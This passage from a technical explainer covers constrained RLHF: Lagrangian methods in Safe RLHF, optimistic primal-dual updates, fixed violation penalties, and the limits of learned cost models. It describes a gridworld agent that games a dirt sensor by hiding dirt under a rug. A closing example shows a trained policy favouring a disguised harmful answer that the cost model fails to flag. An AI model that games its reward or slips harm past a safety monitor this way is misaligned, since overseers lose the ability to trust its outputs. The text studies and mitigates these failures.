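A KL limit restricts how far a policy can move in any direction. A developer who scores several qualities separately can also limit individual scores, for example by maximising helpfulness while keeping harm below a threshold.

### Stopping each reward where it ceases to be useful

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used such limits to counter overoptimisation. They trained GPT-2 to write the next line of an everyday conversation, with two scores as rewards. METEOR measures how closely the wording matches the real reply, and an intent score measures whether the line has the same purpose, such as informing or asking a question. They used the average of several other measures of wording and variety as a proxy for true quality.

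When the researchers maximised either score alone, true quality rose and then fell. They call the score at which quality peaked the proxy point. Because the two scores are correlated, the best pair of values differed from the two separate proxy points. The researchers found that pair by fitting a surface to the results of several runs and taking its highest point. They then compared several ways of training towards it.

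| Method | What the policy maximises | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | A weighted sum of the two scores | KL divergence |
| All-PPO | A weighted sum of the two scores | KL divergence, and each score at most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each score at least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Closeness to the starting model | Each score exactly at its proxy point |

The constrained methods adjust the weight on each score during training. In μ-PPO and ξ-PPO, the weight rises while the score is below its target. In ξ-PPO, the weight can also turn negative, so that training pushes the score back down if it overshoots the target.

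μ-PPO and ξ-PPO reached the highest true quality, with ξ-PPO slightly ahead at the end. All-PPO did worse, which the researchers attribute to unstable training. Setting the thresholds 10% lower made quality level off too early, and setting them 10% higher let training continue past the useful range.

Finding the proxy points took ten runs. A later version adjusted the thresholds during a single run of twice the length and also did well, but the range of workable thresholds was small enough that the search could easily start near a good pair. Every version needs repeated measurements of true quality. The experiment used other automatic metrics for these measurements, so it does not show that people would have preferred the results.

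### Separating helpfulness from harm

*Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) limits harm rather than reward. Labellers compared each pair of responses once for helpfulness and once for harm, and also labelled each response as safe or harmful. They agreed with each other 69.0% of the time on helpfulness and 66.5% on safety, compared with 61.7% when they gave a single overall preference.

The helpfulness comparisons train a reward model r, and the harm comparisons train a cost model c. Latham and Moharrami (2026) point out in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that an absolute threshold also needs a fixed zero, since comparisons determine only the differences between scores. Safe RLHF uses the safe and harmful labels to fix the zero, with training that pushes the cost of harmful responses above zero and the cost of safe responses below it.

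Dai and colleagues would have liked every response to have a cost of at most zero. That is hard to guarantee, so they limited the average instead:

maximise E[r(x, y)] subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ.

The average cost can hide a harmful response. If nine responses in ten have a cost of −1 and the tenth has a cost of 9, the average is 0. The threshold τ was 0 in the first round of training and −3 in the next two.

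### The Lagrangian method

Write R(π) for the policy's average reward and V(π) for its average cost minus τ, so that a positive V means a violation. The Lagrangian combines them with a multiplier λ, which acts as a price on violations:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ·V(π), with λ ≥ 0.

If a fixed policy π breaks the limit, V is positive, and raising the multiplier λ lowers L without bound. If V is zero or negative, the smallest value of L over λ is R(π), reached at λ = 0. Maximising this smallest value over all policies is therefore equivalent to the original constrained problem, because it rules out every policy that breaks the limit and picks the one with the highest reward from the rest.

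Training approaches the solution by updating the policy and the multiplier in turn. The policy update is PPO with a combined advantage,

(A_r − λ·A_c)/(1 + λ),

where A_r and A_c are a response's advantages in reward and in cost. The multiplier update is

log λ ← log λ + α·λ·V,

where α is a step size. Working with the logarithm keeps λ positive.

With the second-round settings of τ = −3, λ = 0.5 and α = 0.04, an average cost of 1 gives V = 4. A response with a reward advantage of 2 and a cost advantage of 3 has a combined advantage of (2 − 1.5)/1.5 = 0.33, so the policy update makes it more likely even though it is more harmful than average. The multiplier update adds 0.08 to log λ, raising λ to 0.54. If the average cost stays at 1, three more updates raise λ to 0.72. The response's combined advantage is then −0.09, and training starts to discourage it. Once the average cost drops below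 −3, V is negative, λ falls, and helpfulness gets more weight again.

Dai and colleagues applied three rounds of this method to the language model Alpaca-7B. Before the second and third rounds, they searched for prompts that still drew harmful responses and added them to the training set. The share of responses that crowdworkers labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and human judges found the final model more helpful. Each round also added new prompts and labels, so the adaptive multiplier accounts for only part of the improvement.

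In a narrower comparison using the first round, seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100 were tested in place of the multiplier. Very high and very low weights improved one quality at the expense of the other. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance but still did worse than Safe RLHF, as judged by GPT-4.

### Two meanings of "saddle point"

The solution of the constrained problem is a saddle point of the Lagrangian L, where no change of policy can raise L and no change of multiplier can lower it. Training should settle there. At a saddle point where training stalls, all the parameters are being adjusted to raise the same objective, and some change to them would still raise it, so training should escape.

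An example from Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, shows what the solution looks like. Answer A earns a reward of 1 and answer B earns 0, but the policy may choose A at most 30% of the time. The reference policy chooses A exactly 30% of the time, and the KL coefficient is 0.05. With p for the probability of A,

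L = p − 0.05·KL − λ(p − 0.3).

The saddle point is at p = 0.3 and λ = 1. When λ = 1, L reduces to 0.3 − 0.05·KL, which is highest at the reference policy. When p = 0.3, the term that λ multiplies is zero, so changing λ cannot lower L. The policy already chooses A as often as the limit allows, so it has not stalled.

### Why the updates can spiral outward

Reaching such a point by gradient steps can be difficult. The simplest case is L = xy, where x tries to raise L and y tries to lower it. The solution is x = y = 0. Simultaneous steps of size 0.1 give

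x_new = x + 0.1y and y_new = y − 0.1x.

Squaring and adding these gives x_new² + y_new² = 1.01·(x² + y²). Each step therefore multiplies the distance from the solution by √1.01, and 100 steps multiply it by 1.01⁵⁰, or about 1.64. Starting from (1, 0), the updates move to (1, −0.1), then to (0.99, −0.2), and continue in a widening spiral. With smaller steps, the distance grows more slowly, but it still grows.

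Constrained training can cycle in the same way. The multiplier rises while the policy breaks the limit, so it is still high when the violation ends. The policy then becomes overcautious, the multiplier falls too far, and the violation returns.

If x and y are updated in turn, each using the other's latest value, the points on L = xy circle the solution without spiralling out or reaching it, but their average approaches it. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that their method is also only guaranteed to converge on average, which is little help to a developer who deploys the final model.

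A KL penalty dampens the cycle because it pulls the policy back towards one point. In the example with two answers, Li and colleagues used steps of 0.6 for both the policy and the multiplier, and ordinary training diverged. Linearising the simultaneous updates around the solution shows that training would have converged with steps below about 0.24.

### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods correct the spiral by anticipating the next gradient. If g_t is the current gradient and g_(t−1) the previous one, the update uses

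2g_t − g_(t−1) = g_t + (g_t − g_(t−1)),

which assumes that the gradient will change again by as much as it just did. On L = xy with steps of 0.1, this bends the path inward. After 100 steps the distance from the solution has fallen to about 0.61 of its initial value.

The full algorithm of Li and colleagues keeps an actual and a predicted version of both the policy and the multiplier. Each round first predicts where the two will go, then moves the actual policy in response to the predicted multiplier, and the actual multiplier in response to the predicted policy. For exact updates over all possible policies, the researchers prove that

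KL(π∗‖π_t) + (λ∗ − λ_t)² ≤ constant·ρ^t, with ρ < 1,

where π∗ and λ∗ are the solution and π_t and λ_t are the actual policy and multiplier after t rounds. The latest policy converges, and not merely the average. The proof requires bounded rewards, some policy that meets the limit with room to spare, and a reference policy that gives every response at least a certain minimum probability.

The guarantee is weaker for a neural network with inexact updates, because the bound has an extra term that can grow to 2/(1 − ρ) times the error term for a single update. If ρ is 0.999, that factor is 2,000.

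Li and colleagues tested a simpler method on a language model. They trained Alpaca-7B with ordinary PPO, using the reward and cost models from Safe RLHF, and applied the optimistic correction only to log λ. They chose settings that would make ordinary training unstable, with a policy learning rate about five times that of Dai and colleagues and a multiplier step size at least 12 times as large. The optimistic version met the safety limit and kept a competitive reward, while the ordinary version ended up less safe. Li and colleagues used the same reward and cost models for training and scoring, so the test shows better control of the proxies under large steps. It does not show that the responses were less harmful, or that the correction helps at normal settings.

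### A fixed penalty instead of a multiplier

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, avoid the moving multiplier altogether. Their method, CS-RLHF, maximises

R(π) − λ·max(V(π), 0),

with a fixed λ. The penalty disappears once the policy meets the limit, so the policy gains nothing from being more cautious than the limit requires. This makes a large difference in the example with two answers, where the right share of answer A is 30%. The table compares the optimal policies under the two kinds of fixed penalty.

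| λ | Share of A, penalty λ(p − 0.3) | Share of A, penalty λ·max(p − 0.3, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 76% | 76% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 1.1 | 5.5% | 30% |
| 1.5 | 0.002% | 30% |

The ordinary penalty works only at exactly λ = 1. The penalty on violations works at any λ from 1 upwards.

In general, the penalty weight λ bounds how far the policy that maximises the penalised objective can exceed the limit. This policy scores at least as well on that objective as the best policy within the limit, which incurs no penalty. The maximising policy's penalty is therefore no larger than the reward it gains over the other policy, and that gain is at most the full range of the rewards. Setting λ to this range divided by ε is enough to keep the violation within ε. Pandit and colleagues state the condition as λ ≥ R_max/ε for rewards between −R_max and R_max, but the range is then 2R_max, so the argument requires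 λ ≥ 2R_max/ε.

With rewards between 0 and 10 and a tolerated violation of 0.01, λ would have to be 1,000. Training would then weight harm a thousand times as heavily as helpfulness when harm is just above the limit, and ignore harm when it is just below. Pandit and colleagues used a moderate λ in practice, so the theorem's guarantee does not cover the model they trained.

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that developers should use constraints rather than fixed penalties whenever a requirement is non-negotiable. As a counterexample, they minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2 while keeping sin x at or below 0.5. The answer is x = π/6. A fixed penalty instead minimises cos x + c·sin x, which is concave over the interval, so its minimum is always at one end and no value of c gives π/6. If c is below 1, the minimum is at π/2, which breaks the limit. If c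 is above 1, it is at 0, which is needlessly cautious.

Ramirez and colleagues exempt penalties that apply only to violations, so this example does not count against CS-RLHF. Such a penalty gives π/6 for any coefficient above 1.73. Their practical objection still applies because someone has to choose the coefficient, and Pandit and colleagues chose theirs by testing several values. In an experiment on removing half of a network's connections, Ramirez and colleagues needed five training runs to find a suitable fixed penalty, but only one with an adaptive multiplier. The multiplier made a run between 1.6% and 5.2% longer in their two comparisons. They concede that penalties are simpler, and better suited to preferences that a developer is willing to trade off. They also warn that a model can meet a limit during training and break it on new data.

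Across 1,172 prompts, human judges gave CS-RLHF a win rate of 59% against Safe RLHF for harmlessness and 54% for helpfulness. These results don't settle the dispute, because CS-RLHF also has a new cost model and the comparison doesn't isolate the penalty's contribution.

### A complete case in a small world

*Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) describes an environment in which every exploit can be counted. A robot moves around a grid of 25 cells, four containing dirt and one containing a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one unit at a time, or cover dirt with a rug. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin. The proxy reward comes from a sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty, so covering dirt raises it as much as removing dirt does.

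Osei trained one agent on the sensor's readings alone. A second agent incurred a cost of 1 each time it covered dirt, and another 1 if it was still carrying dirt when the episode ended. Its training reward was the gain in the sensor's reading minus twice this cost.

| Final policy over 40 steps | Sensor alone | Sensor with penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Units covered | 2 | 0 |
| Units delivered (true reward) | 0 | 2 |
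| Units still in hand at the end | 0 | 1 |
| Gain in the sensor's reading | 2 | 3 |

The penalty ended the covering, and the true reward rose from 0 to 2 out of a possible 4. The second policy's total cost of 1 with no covering means that the agent finished still holding a unit of dirt, although Osei describes the policy as free of abandoned dirt as well. Discounting may have weakened the deterrent, because the agent values a reward 5% less for each step of delay. A penalty of 2 that is 14 steps away therefore weighs less than the immediate gain of 1 from picking up dirt.

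In this world the proxy, the true reward and the cost fit together exactly. Every unit that stops looking dirty ends up covered, delivered or in the robot's hand, so

gain in the sensor's reading = units delivered + cost.

Subtracting the cost once from the proxy would give the true reward. Osei subtracted it twice, which leaves deliveries minus cost. The agent never observed the true reward, but it could be computed from the proxy and the cost. If the environment stopped the robot before the cost could exceed a limit K, deliveries would be at least the sensor's gain minus K in every episode. Osei proved this stricter guarantee but did not train an agent with that limit.

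In addition to the penalty, the second agent had 800 training episodes instead of 500, and demonstrations of honest cleaning made up half of each training batch. In an earlier version, new experience gradually overwrote the demonstrations, and the true reward fell back towards that of the first agent. The penalty made covering unprofitable, but the agent apparently still needed examples to learn the longer route to the bin, so the exploit and the stall needed separate remedies. The result comes from a single grid layout.

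### A learned cost is also a proxy

Osei could write down an exact cost because the environment has only two ways to cheat. A developer of a language model usually has to learn the cost from labels, and the policy can then exploit errors in the learned cost.

The cost models in these experiments made many errors. In the three rounds of Safe RLHF, they correctly classified 84.5% to 95.6% of test responses as safe or harmful. Pandit and colleagues found that the Safe RLHF cost model reacted to alarming words. For example, it gave an unsafe rating to a refusal that called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Their own cost model accepted 786 of 1,000 responses from the Safe RLHF policy, but human experts judged 72 of those unsafe.

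Pandit and colleagues attribute part of the problem to comparisons, which grow faster in number than labels and can push a safe response's score above zero. That explanation doesn't fit the published Safe RLHF loss, which includes both responses' labels with every comparison. A flexible model could satisfy both the comparisons and the labels by giving all safe responses different negative scores.

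Several later methods strengthen the constraint. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that Safe RLHF offers no formal guarantee about how likely the trained model is to meet the cost limit, and aims to provide one. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes a successor to Safe RLHF that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. A stricter constraint on a learned cost still does not prevent harm that the cost model cannot detect.

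If a developer knows that the average learned cost is wrong by at most ε, tightening the threshold by ε is enough to keep the true average within the limit. Latham and Moharrami derive such error bounds for scores that are weighted sums of known features. They caution that the bounds do not automatically apply to neural reward models whose features are learned at the same time.

The danger is greatest when harmful responses also earn more reward. Suppose the reference policy gives a safe answer 98% of the time, an openly harmful one 1% of the time and a disguised harmful one 1% of the time. Both harmful answers earn 0.5 more reward than the safe one, but the cost model assigns a cost of 1 to the open one and 0 to the disguised one. With λ = 1 and a KL coefficient of 0.1, the optimal policy gives the disguised answer 60% of the time, while the average measured cost falls from 0.01 to 0.00003.
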